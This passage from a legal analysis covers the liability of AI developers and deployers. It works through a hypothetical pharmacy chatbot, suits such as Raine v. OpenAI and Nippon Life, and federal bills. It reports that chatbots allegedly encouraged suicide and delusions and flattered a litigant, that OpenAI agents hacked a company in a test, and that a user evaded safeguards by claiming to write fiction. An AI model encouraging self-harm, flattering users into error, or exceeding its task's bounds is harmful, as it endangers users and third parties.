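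The pharmacy customer's complaint doesn't involve an inseparable capability, because the developer could add a question about what else the customer is taking without removing any of the model's knowledge of ibuprofen. The developer's better argument is that the extra question has drawbacks, which the risk-utility test is designed to weigh.

### The pharmacy chatbot in numbers

All the figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose that people ask the model 5 million questions about painkillers a year, across every business that uses it, and that 12 of them suffer serious bleeding because it failed to ask about blood thinners. Each injury costs $1 million. The developer could take one of three steps:

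- It could warn deployers, at almost no cost, that the model misses drug interactions. Some act on the warning, which prevents two injuries.
- It could also train the model to ask about other medicines, for $2 million a year. Each extra question wastes ten cents' worth of somebody's time, or $500,000 in all. Together with the warning, this prevents ten injuries, since some customers forget what they take.
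- It could instead combine the warning with a refusal to discuss painkillers. That prevents all 12 injuries but takes away 5 million answers worth $5 each.

| Measure | Injuries left | Cost of injuries | Cost of the measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | $12 million | $0 | $12 million |
| Warning only | 10 | $10 million | About $0 | $10 million |
| Warning, and the model asks | 2 | $2 million | $2.5 million | $4.5 million |
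| Warning, and the model refuses | 0 | $0 | $25 million | $25 million |

The warning is worth giving, but ten injuries still occur with it, and the developer could prevent eight of them for $2.5 million. Comment l describes this situation, and the customer has a good design claim. A claim that the model should have refused to answer would be weak. Refusal may be even worse than the table shows, because some people would get poorer advice elsewhere.

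The result depends on how many deployers act on the warning. If the warning alone prevented eight of the 12 injuries, training the model to ask would prevent only two more, and $2.5 million would be too much to pay for that. A developer whose customers were all hospitals with attentive pharmacists might be in that position. Even with the poorly heeded warning, the redesign would not be worthwhile if each extra question cost legitimate users more than $1.20.

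Juries do not normally fill in a table like this one, and a developer would contest every number in it. But the developer would probably have the best data on how often people ask its model about painkillers, and in California it would also have the burden of proof.

### When the developer supplies only a component

A developer can argue that it sold only a component and that somebody else made the product. Under Section 5 of the 1998 Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component was itself defective and the defect caused the harm. The supplier of a sound component is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and the defect caused the harm. Giving technical advice does not normally count as substantial participation. Without this limit on liability, a company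 that made ordinary switches would have to study the design of every appliance that used one.

Like the switch, a general-purpose model has thousands of uses that its maker did not choose. But the model also writes the sentence that tells a customer to take ibuprofen, and its maker keeps operating it after the sale. A court would probably ask whether the fault was in the model before the deployer began working with it. In the case of Kumma, the AI teddy bear, OpenAI had said that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so the child's lawyer could argue that the model was a defective component. If the toy maker had instead instructed a sound model to talk about matches, section 5 would suggest that the toy maker was responsible.

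The pharmacy chatbot is a harder case. The developer could reasonably argue that its model is sound, because hospital software may already supply the patient's list of medicines, and asking about them there would be a nuisance. It could add that the pharmacy chain should have told the model to ask, since the chain knew it was not supplying a list. The customer could answer that the developer could have trained the model to ask whenever it has no list, which would not bother the hospital.

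The part of the rule about participation could affect how developers treat their customers. Supplying only tools, such as those Google supplies to CVS, probably counts as technical help. Engineers who worked with a pharmacy chain to design its chatbot would be participating in the integration. A developer that helps its deployers build safer products may therefore take on more liability than one that only sends them a manual, although the help should also make injuries less likely.

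*A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) argues that courts should ask which party can prevent the harm most cheaply, known as the cheapest cost avoider. It finds that both the majority and the dissent in *DeVries*, the asbestos case, reasoned this way. The majority thought the maker of the bare metal equipment was often better placed to warn about the finished product, while the dissenters thought the maker of the asbestos parts was. With AI, the answer may depend on the number of deployers. If 200 deployers each had to spend $50,000 on a filter for drug interactions, they would spend $10 million in total, while the developer could retrain the model for $2 million (again, illustrative figures). But if the danger comes from one deployer's instructions, that deployer can remove it at almost no cost.

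### Product liability or negligence

Sharkey prefers product liability because courts then judge the finished product, so a developer cannot win simply by showing that it followed respectable procedures. A design claim can also succeed when a different design would have reduced risk only slightly, if the product is used widely enough for the reduction to matter. Sharkey adds that lawsuits reveal information about dangers that regulators do not yet understand. Drug regulators have the same difficulty even after extensive trials, because some side effects appear only when a much larger and more varied population takes the drug.

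Ramakrishnan thinks the focus on design will sometimes mislead juries. Developers find a model's weights through an automated process of trial and error, rather than choosing them as an engineer chooses the position of a blade, and may then fail to test the result properly. The developer can also be careless in ways unrelated to the model. For example, its monitoring system might flag the pharmacy chain's unattended chatbot, and the employees who should review the flag might ignore it. A jury asked to consider "an alternative design" may not know what to do with that evidence, whereas in a negligence case it can decide whether the developer took reasonable care.

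In reply to a similar objection, Sharkey argues that a plaintiff can use a developer's choices about training data and testing as evidence in a product claim. That is true of choices that affected the model, but it doesn't help much with the ignored flag. A plaintiff can often bring both claims, though Ramakrishnan warns that losing one may defeat the other. A California court once reasoned that if a car's design was not defective, General Motors could not have been negligent in designing it.

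Causation can be hard to prove in a negligence claim. A customer who argues that the developer did too little testing has to show that more testing would have prevented the injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, considers this a serious obstacle because nobody can trace the cause through the model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement when a defendant's carelessness made a certain kind of accident more likely and that kind of accident then happened. Ramakrishnan would also let a plaintiff reach the jury by proving only that the model clearly malfunctioned. That would help the family of a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to commit suicide, but it might not help the pharmacy customer, since a jury could see the model's failure to ask a question as an ordinary limitation rather than a malfunction.

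Sharkey has since taken a less uniform position. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), she and Abraham argue that treating all AI as a product, or all of it as a service, will usually be unworkable. They would apply negligence, product liability or strict liability depending on the use and the type of harm.

Escaping product liability would help a developer less than it might hope. Design claims already depend heavily on reasonableness, and *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* concludes that it no longer seems possible to argue otherwise. Uloth won on a negligence claim, and negligence law applies to AI developers whether or not a model is a product.

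## Usage policies as evidence in lawsuits against AI developers

A developer accused of selling a badly designed model can try the misuse defence, arguing that the harm came from a use it neither intended nor could reasonably foresee. A usage policy seems to support this defence when the user broke a specific rule in it, but the rule also suggests that the developer expected some people to break it. Lawyers suing AI developers have begun to use the developers' own documents against them.

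### When misuse excuses the maker

If someone stands on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb and the seat collapses, the maker can't escape liability by calling this misuse, because everybody knows that people stand on chairs. The maker would have a much better defence if the owner had used the chair to prop up a car. California's standard jury instruction requires the maker to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it.

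A user's misuse can reduce the damages a maker owes even if the misuse was foreseeable. A California jury can divide the fault between the maker and the user, so if it awards $1 million and puts 20 per cent of the fault on the user, the maker owes $800,000.

A written prohibition helps the developer when fault is divided, since the user had notice of the rule. But it also weakens the developer's claim that the use was unforeseeable, because it shows that the developer had thought of that use.

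A ban in a usage policy can be weak evidence that the developer expected the banned use. Some policies contain dozens of restrictions, and the lawyers who draft them may list dangers they don't expect to occur. The developer's monitoring records would be stronger evidence if they showed thousands of users breaking a particular rule every week.

Foreseeing misuse also doesn't make a product defective. Knife makers know that a few buyers will stab people, but a knife that couldn't stab anyone would be bad at cutting. An injured person who defeats the misuse defence has removed only one of the developer's defences, and still needs a good claim about the design or the warnings.

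### *Raine v. OpenAI*

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Adam had used ChatGPT directly, so the case involves no deployer. The family's account comes from the *First Amended Complaint* by their law firm, Edelson PC, and its claims remain allegations.

The family argues that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had a defective design under both of California's tests. They say OpenAI gave it conflicting instructions not to encourage self-harm and never to leave the conversation. OpenAI had built the model to refuse requests that would infringe copyright, but not to end conversations about self-harm. The family also blames features that encouraged emotional dependence, such as a lasting memory of personal details and a tendency to agree with the user. By their account, OpenAI's automated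 moderation flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, without triggering any intervention.

In their failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI did not tell users or parents about the risk of dependence or the limits of its safety features. They say Adam's parents could have supervised his use or stopped it if they had been adequately warned.

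Much of the design claim relies on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The family alleges that OpenAI originally had ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm, then replaced this rule in May 2024 with an instruction to give users a space to feel heard. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

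If the family can prove this, it would damage a misuse defence more than the usage policy does, because OpenAI would have kept its rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm while loosening the matching restriction on the model. The earlier refusal would also be evidence that an alternative design was feasible, since OpenAI had already used it.

OpenAI could reply that the old refusal was not clearly safer. Someone in distress who gets a one-line refusal may be worse off than someone who gets a sympathetic answer and a phone number. Edelson PC cites a possible compromise from a letter that a group of clinicians published in September 2025. The clinicians proposed that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal thoughts by stating that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

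### OpenAI's answer to the family

OpenAI filed its answer, the formal response to a complaint, on November 25, 2025. Cuthbertson (2025) reports in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claiming he violated terms and conditions* that OpenAI suggested the causes of the teenager's death could include misuse or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT.

OpenAI accused Adam Raine of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI cited its terms of use, which require every user to follow its usage policies, and that those policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also cited a clause in which users accept that they use the service at their "sole risk", according to *OpenAI denies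 allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, an NBC News report reposted by 1001rss.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI wrote the parental permission rule because teenagers use ChatGPT, so the rule gives little support to a claim that the use was unforeseeable. The family also alleges that OpenAI had no meaningful way to check ages. The self-harm rule is difficult to apply because a person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is not obviously using it "for" self-harm. If the family is right about the Model Spec, OpenAI had also instructed the model to continue those conversations.

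OpenAI has a better argument about the safety measures, because deliberately bypassing a safeguard looks like misuse in the ordinary sense. Adam's parents themselves said he got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as building a character. But pretending to write fiction is one of the best-known ways around a chatbot's restrictions. A jury could find this tactic foreseeable and still assign some fault to the user.

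The "sole risk" clause is probably weaker. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), the California Supreme Court refused to let a car dealer use its sales contract to avoid strict liability for an injury. If ChatGPT is a product, the same reasoning should apply to its terms of use. Minors in California can also usually cancel their contracts.

OpenAI's denial that ChatGPT caused the death doesn't depend on its terms of use. According to Carrier Management, OpenAI's lawyers said that Adam had reported recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family would have to persuade a jury that a different design would probably have changed the outcome, which is harder to establish than whether Adam broke the terms of use.

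### What judges have decided about ChatGPT

The main rulings reported in the California cases have been procedural. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that Judge Murphy combined *Raine* with 11 other suits on February 3, 2026. OpenAI supported this, while Adam's father and the plaintiff in another case opposed it. Murphy also suspended any challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over the combined cases, which postponed decisions on shared questions such as whether ChatGPT is a product.

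Later that month, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases, which OpenAI expected to join the same proceeding. In August, Judge Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The families were still pursuing the case in San Francisco on December 1, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared.

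In a separate federal suit over a murder-suicide, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in a way that fed a mentally ill man's delusions. OpenAI argued that the suit was too similar to one in state court, but in April 2026 Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The judge doubted that the state case would resolve everything (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). None of these rulings decides whether a violation of a usage policy excuses the developer.

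### *Nippon Life* and the ban on legal advice

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, relies on OpenAI's own rules. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon, her employer's insurer, in January 2024. About a year later, her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts that she allegedly uploaded the lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT agreed that she had. She fired her lawyers and, according to Nippon, filed more than 60 documents written by ChatGPT in two lawsuits. One citation in those documents was invented.

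In March 2026 Nippon sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in a federal court in Chicago. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence.

Nippon also uses a change in OpenAI's rules as evidence. *Designed to Cross*, a post from Stanford Law School's CodeX centre for law and computing, describes the change as a ban on relying on ChatGPT for legal advice. By the post's interpretation of the complaint, Nippon treats the ban as an admission that OpenAI saw the danger and changed its terms instead of its product.

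The law firm Baker Donelson found that a version of OpenAI's usage policies bans giving tailored advice that requires a licence, though an earlier version may have contained a similar ban. The post dates the change to October 2024, but October 2025 may be right.

The date of the ban affects both sides' arguments because Dela Torre began asking ChatGPT for advice around the beginning of 2025. If the ban already existed, OpenAI can argue that she broke it, and Nippon can reply that OpenAI knew about the danger and still let ChatGPT draft her motions. If the ban came in October 2025, she could not have broken it when she first asked for advice, and it would be weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew then.

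A later change might also be inadmissible for Nippon's main purpose. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a plaintiff from proving negligence, a defect or the need for a warning by showing that the defendant took a precaution after the harm. Without this rule, companies might hesitate to fix dangerous products. The court can admit the evidence for some other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies that it was.

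But the rule covers only measures that would have made the earlier harm less likely. To keep the policy change out of evidence, OpenAI might have to argue that a sentence in its terms would have deterred Dela Torre. Nippon could argue that the rule does not apply because the sentence would have made no difference.

California is more favorable to plaintiffs because its supreme court declined to apply the state's equivalent rule to strict liability in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The Raine family may therefore be able to use as evidence the parental controls that OpenAI introduced after they sued, at least for their strict liability claims.

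### Whether a prohibition is a safeguard

Stanford Law School's post says of OpenAI's ban, "A terms-of-service prohibition is not a guardrail. It is text." The post argues that a court should ask whether OpenAI built adequate controls, not whether each answer amounted to practising law. A court could then apply the same standard to the next AI system without examining every conversation. OpenAI had also advertised that ChatGPT could pass the bar exam, which invited people to rely on it for legal help. A drug maker can similarly undo its own warning through promotion.

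The post proposes that the software refuse to draw legal conclusions about a user's own case, whatever the user says. The software should also keep a record of its reasoning and disclose what information it lacks about the court and its rules. The post concedes that no court had yet applied product liability to generative AI in this setting.

The general point is sound, because a warning does not excuse a design the maker could reasonably have made safer. The proposed refusal is more doubtful, because nearly every useful answer to a legal question applies law to somebody's facts, and many people who ask a chatbot can't afford a lawyer. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI called ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice". Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 per cent of filings by people representing themselves, so a complete refusal would affect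 many of them.

A smaller change might have been enough in Dela Torre's case. ChatGPT could have told her that courts rarely reopen settled claims and suggested that she consult a second lawyer. A jury would more readily accept that as a reasonable alternative design.

OpenAI's main response is that Nippon's claims require knowledge and intent, which it says ChatGPT cannot have. Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal work and then describing it as software that predicts words. Both positions can be true, since a book of legal forms can help people without intending anything. The praise is more of a problem for a misuse defence, because OpenAI can hardly call it unforeseeable that people without lawyers use ChatGPT for help if it tells the court that this is one of ChatGPT's benefits.

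Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT. It argued that OpenAI is responsible for its tool under product liability law, showed its own intent through the way it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. The last claim matters most for usage policies, because a developer that monitors for violations may learn that a particular person is breaking a rule. Nippon would still need proof that someone at OpenAI had noticed these chats, or at least that its software had flagged them.

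The motion to dismiss was pending when Kalish wrote on October 9, 2026, so the court had not yet ruled on any of these arguments.

### Safety reports as evidence

Litigants can also cite a developer's safety reports. Nippon cited OpenAI's report on an incident in which a group of its AI agents hacked into the company Hugging Face. The report described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, which Nippon contrasts with OpenAI's account of ChatGPT as a predictor of words. The report is weak evidence of what ChatGPT knew about Dela Torre's settlement, because it concerns agents pursuing a goal in a test.

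OpenAI may invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Stanford Law School's post *Architectural Negligence* argues that OpenAI will struggle to present itself as a neutral conduit because its system card explains how it shapes and filters the model's answers. A defence lawyer could reply that the same card shows OpenAI warned of the remaining risks, which might help against a failure-to-warn claim even if the card hurts OpenAI on Section 230.

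The post supports its prediction with two verdicts against Meta in March 2026. A New Mexico jury found that the company had misled consumers about safety, and the court ordered $375 million in civil penalties. The next day, a California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube for negligently designing features that caused addiction. The post overstates the similarity to Nippon's case by calling the legal setup identical. The California case concerned an injury to a user, whereas Nippon is a company whose loss was purely financial, which is harder to recover in negligence.

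### The shooting in Florida and the states' complaints

A developer can foresee a kind of misuse without foreseeing a particular crime. After a gunman attacked Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the shooting. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

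A policy that forbids planning violence shows that the developer expected someone to try it, but not that the developer knew about this man. His conversations would be better evidence of that, especially if OpenAI's monitoring had flagged them. The warning at issue would also differ from drug warnings, because telling a user that a chatbot makes mistakes would not protect the people that user intends to shoot.

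On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed separate but coordinated complaints against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. The states object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, and say that users can easily get around some of its guardrails. They also accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable" when it has given dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

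These are still allegations, but they make OpenAI's disclaimers relevant in a different way, because the court in a deception case asks what the company led people to believe. OpenAI could point to its warnings that answers may be wrong. The states could reply that a parent sees the age rating when downloading the app and may never open the terms of use. A disclaimer that contradicts the advertising might even suggest that the company knew its advertising was too optimistic.

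Florida sued OpenAI separately in June. Its attorney general wants a court to stop the company from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. OpenAI could not meet either demand by adding to its usage policy.

### When another business stands in between

Most of these cases concern people who used the developer's own chatbot. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* involves something closer to a supply chain. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had used Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. In October 2024, after his death, she sued the company that ran the app, its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously worked on language models.

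In May 2025 Judge Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app itself, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in its conversations. A complaint about a missing age check would therefore concern the product, but a complaint about the content of one answer might not. That could be a problem for the customer whom a pharmacy chatbot told to take ibuprofen. The customer would do better to describe the defect as the chatbot's failure to ask about other medicines.

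Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google supplied the underlying technology and helped integrate it into the app. An upstream supplier had to defend itself even though another company ran the product. But the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could test them. Google was also allegedly much more involved than a developer that sells access to customers it doesn't know.

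In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case, businesses stood between a software supplier and the people affected. Derek Mobley said that Workday's screening software had unfairly rejected him for jobs at many companies. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The employers' own role did not protect Workday at that stage. The decision concerned employment law, not a duty to warn, so it offers only limited help to somebody injured by a chatbot.

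In the pharmacy case, the customer with the sore knee did not misuse the chatbot by asking about a painkiller, since it is meant to answer such questions. The customer also never agreed to the developer's usage policy. The developer would have to blame the pharmacy chain for running the chatbot without a pharmacist, in breach of the rule on professional review.

That breach is good evidence that the chain was at fault, and it might persuade a jury to put most of the blame on the chain. It is much weaker evidence that the misuse was unforeseeable. The developer wrote the rule because some businesses would otherwise give medical advice without review, and it had good reason to expect that a few would do so anyway. If the developer's monitoring had also flagged the chain's chatbot, the customer's lawyer would want the jury to see those records alongside the policy.

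## Statutes and bills that divide responsibility between developers and deployers

Courts may take years to decide whether a warning to a deployer protects an AI developer, but legislatures could settle the matter sooner. Their laws and bills differ most in what a developer would gain by documenting its model well. In the US Congress, the *RISE Act of 2025* would reward good documentation with immunity, whereas the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would give such documentation much less weight. The European Union has already enacted the AI Act, which regulators enforce, and the Product Liability Directive, under which injured people can sue.

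| Law | Status in December 2026 | What good documentation gains the developer |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Federal bill, not enacted | Immunity for errors when a licensed professional uses the product for a client |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal bill, not enacted | A defence to the warning claim, but not to the design claim |
| EU AI Act | In force, with the high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Compliance, and sometimes a transfer of regulatory duties to the deployer |
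| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Some help in showing that the product was safe, but no cure for a defect |

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act as S. 2081 in June 2025. The bill comes close to writing the learned intermediary doctrine into AI law. A developer would be immune from civil liability for errors its product makes when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. The professional must have specialised training and a licence, owe clients a duty of care, and exercise independent judgement when using the tool.

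A hospital doctor who asks a model about a dose would meet that definition, and so would a pharmacist who consults it. The customer with the sore knee would not, so the developer would have no immunity for the ibuprofen answer on the pharmacy chain's website. If the model gave the same wrong answer to a pharmacist and to a customer on the website, only the person who got it through the pharmacist would lose the claim against the developer.

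Companies that did not train the model can also qualify for the immunity, because anyone who sells an AI product under their own name counts as a developer. To qualify, a firm that builds medical software on another company's model would have to publish details of the model's training and testing that it could get only from that company.

To qualify, a developer must publish a model card and the model specification before deployment and keep both up to date. The model card covers the training data sources, the tests and their results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards. The model specification consists of the instructions that set the product's basic behaviour, including the system prompt, any constitution used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. The developer may redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must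 justify each redaction in writing.

The developer must also give professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of the product's known limitations, its failure modes and the fields it suits. This would improve on most current system cards, which are written largely for researchers and governments. A doctor would get something more like a drug label, although no agency would approve the text and the bill would not require the doctor to read it.

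The model card must describe the product "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers", so the required quality depends on what other developers do. If one developer starts testing for drug interactions, the others may have to follow, but a card without such a test could still qualify if no developer does this testing.

#### The 30-day update

A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material way the product fails. Suppose it learns on March 1 that its model misses interactions with a common blood thinner, so it has until March 31 to update the documents. If a patient is hurt on March 20, the developer apparently keeps its immunity even if it has told nobody about the problem. If a patient is hurt on April 10 and the documents still don't mention the problem, the developer loses its immunity only if the missing update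 caused the injury.

That last condition is a familiar obstacle in drug cases. The patient would probably have to show that the doctor would have read the update and acted on it. That would only remove the immunity, and the patient would still have to prove that the developer was at fault under state law.

The disclosure period begins when the developer "discovers" the failure, so a developer that does little testing after release will have less to disclose. The bill requires continuous maintenance of the documents but doesn't require anyone to look for new failures.

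#### What the immunity covers

The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, so it does cover ordinary negligence, such as carelessly failing to test a medical model on blood thinners. The bill defines an error partly as a false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. Without the immunity, negligence law would be most likely to hold the developer responsible for these errors.

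The bill also sets no minimum level of safety. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model misses 30 per cent of dangerous drug combinations, and that a cheap change to its training would cut this to 5 per cent. The developer could publish the 30 per cent figure, leave the model as it is, and keep its immunity unless a court found that decision reckless. It would argue that it had told every doctor about the problem.

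The RISE Act is more generous to developers than the common-law doctrine it resembles, which deals only with warnings. The Act covers civil liability for errors in general, so good documentation would let a developer defeat a design claim too.

#### The arguments for and against it

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, 2025) presents the bill as a trade in which professionals remain responsible for their advice but learn what the AI can and cannot do before relying on it. Lummis also argues that developers currently face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differences between states' liability rules discourage investment. She denies that the bill grants blanket immunity. PYMNTS contrasted the bill with a moratorium on state AI laws that Congress was then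 considering, which was much broader and did not impose such conditions on developers.

The trade has some merit because few developers publish everything the bill requires, and a hospital could use the information to choose between models. Lummis's argument is weaker where disclosure gives the professional no practical way to catch the error. A doctor who knows that a model invents studies 2 per cent of the time still doesn't know which study is invented. If the doctor reasonably trusted the answer, the patient may have no claim against the doctor, and the RISE Act would remove the claim against the developer.

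Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project advised Lummis's office on the draft, tentatively supported the bill but raised other objections. He argued that a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret, that 30 days might be too long in an emergency, and that companies might redact too much. The first objection matters most for the public, because a developer confident of winning lawsuits, or with very dangerous information to hide, has the least reason to accept the offer.

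The immunity would override state law, except for claims of fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, but Congress had not enacted it by its proposed start date of December 1, 2025.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue under federal law. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill is meant to encourage safe systems by holding companies accountable for their choices, without prescribing the steps they must take. In August 2026, the *AI LEAD Act* page on PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, still listed the bill's status as introduced.

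The bill would let a plaintiff bring four kinds of claim against a developer: careless design, inadequate instructions or warnings, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. For a design claim, the plaintiff would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, as in the 1998 Restatement, unless the existing design is manifestly unreasonable. Unlike American negligence law, the bill would also cover purely financial losses, so a law firm's client might be able to sue over a bad contract clause.

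Good documentation would help mainly with the warning claim. Under the bill, a warning must give enough information about foreseeable risks and safe use for "an ordinary user of the covered product". The bill doesn't mention learned intermediaries, but a developer could argue that the ordinary user of a hospital system is a doctor, which would bring back part of the drug rule. That argument would be hard to make about a chatbot for pharmacy customers. Developers need not warn about obvious risks, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18, so the maker of a talking bear, or the company that supplied its model, couldn't easily argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes.

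The bill could also make statements in a system card express warranties, which include any material, positive statement or description relating to the product. If a card reported that a model catches 95 per cent of dangerous drug combinations but it catches only 70 per cent, a customer injured because of the difference could sue. Under current contracts, even the deployer would struggle to do that. Developers would have a reason to check their figures, but also to publish fewer favourable ones.

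#### When the deployer answers instead

A deployer would be liable as if it were a developer if it made a substantial modification, meaning a deliberate change to the product's purpose, function or design that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The same would apply if the deployer intentionally misused the product contrary to its intended use and that misuse caused the harm.

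Fine-tuning would often fall outside the first category, because developers sell tools for it and expect customers to use them. Usage policies have some value under the second category. If the developer has not specified an intended use, a court must infer it from the developer's target market and how it distributes the product. A clear rule that a pharmacist must review medical advice would help show that the pharmacy chain misused the model by running it unattended. The chain would then be liable alongside the developer, because another party's misuse doesn't by itself defeat the pharmacy customer's design claim.

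If the chain had followed the developer's rules, the court would have to dismiss it from the case on request, as long as the developer was a party, within the court's jurisdiction, and able to pay. This is nearly the opposite of the result in a drug case, where an adequate warning can leave the patient with a claim only against the physician. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer is liable in its place and can seek reimbursement later. That would protect a customer if the chatbot ran on a model from a foreign company with no American assets.

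The rule is surprisingly lenient toward careless deployers. A chain that forgot to connect its prescription records has neither modified nor misused the model, so it might leave the federal case while the developer remained. State negligence law could still apply to the chain, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict.

#### Limits on contracts

A developer could not use its contract with a deployer to waive rights or to "unreasonably" limit its liability for harm the product causes. The same restriction would apply to consumer terms. Anthropic's cap on its liability at 12 months' fees would be open to challenge, as would a clause that makes users accept a chatbot at their sole risk.

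The bill is less clear about indemnities. If the contract requires the pharmacy chain to reimburse the developer for a $400,000 judgment, the developer could argue that the contract doesn't limit its liability, because it remains fully liable to the customer. The chain would reply that allowing such indemnities makes the restriction easy to avoid. A court would have to decide, unless Congress settled the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

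*New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a note by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, separately objects that the bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. This could be unfair to companies that priced and designed their products under the old rules.

### The SAFE AI Act and other drafts

Congress received several new proposals in 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, published in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answering questions (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability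 proposal*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet federal safety standards, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. None of it had become law as of December 4, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

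The liability clause seems to suit agents better than chatbots. If a model is told to fix some software and breaks into another company's network, the developer didn't intend the action and the victim is plainly a third party. But the pharmacy customer asked the model a question and got an answer, so a developer might argue that there was no unintended action or that the customer wasn't a third party. The final wording could settle both points.

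The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline that uses documentation differently from the RISE Act. Companies would have to produce safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. Jacobs wanted a law under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise", and a usage policy is partly a company's promise about how it will police its customers.

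### State laws

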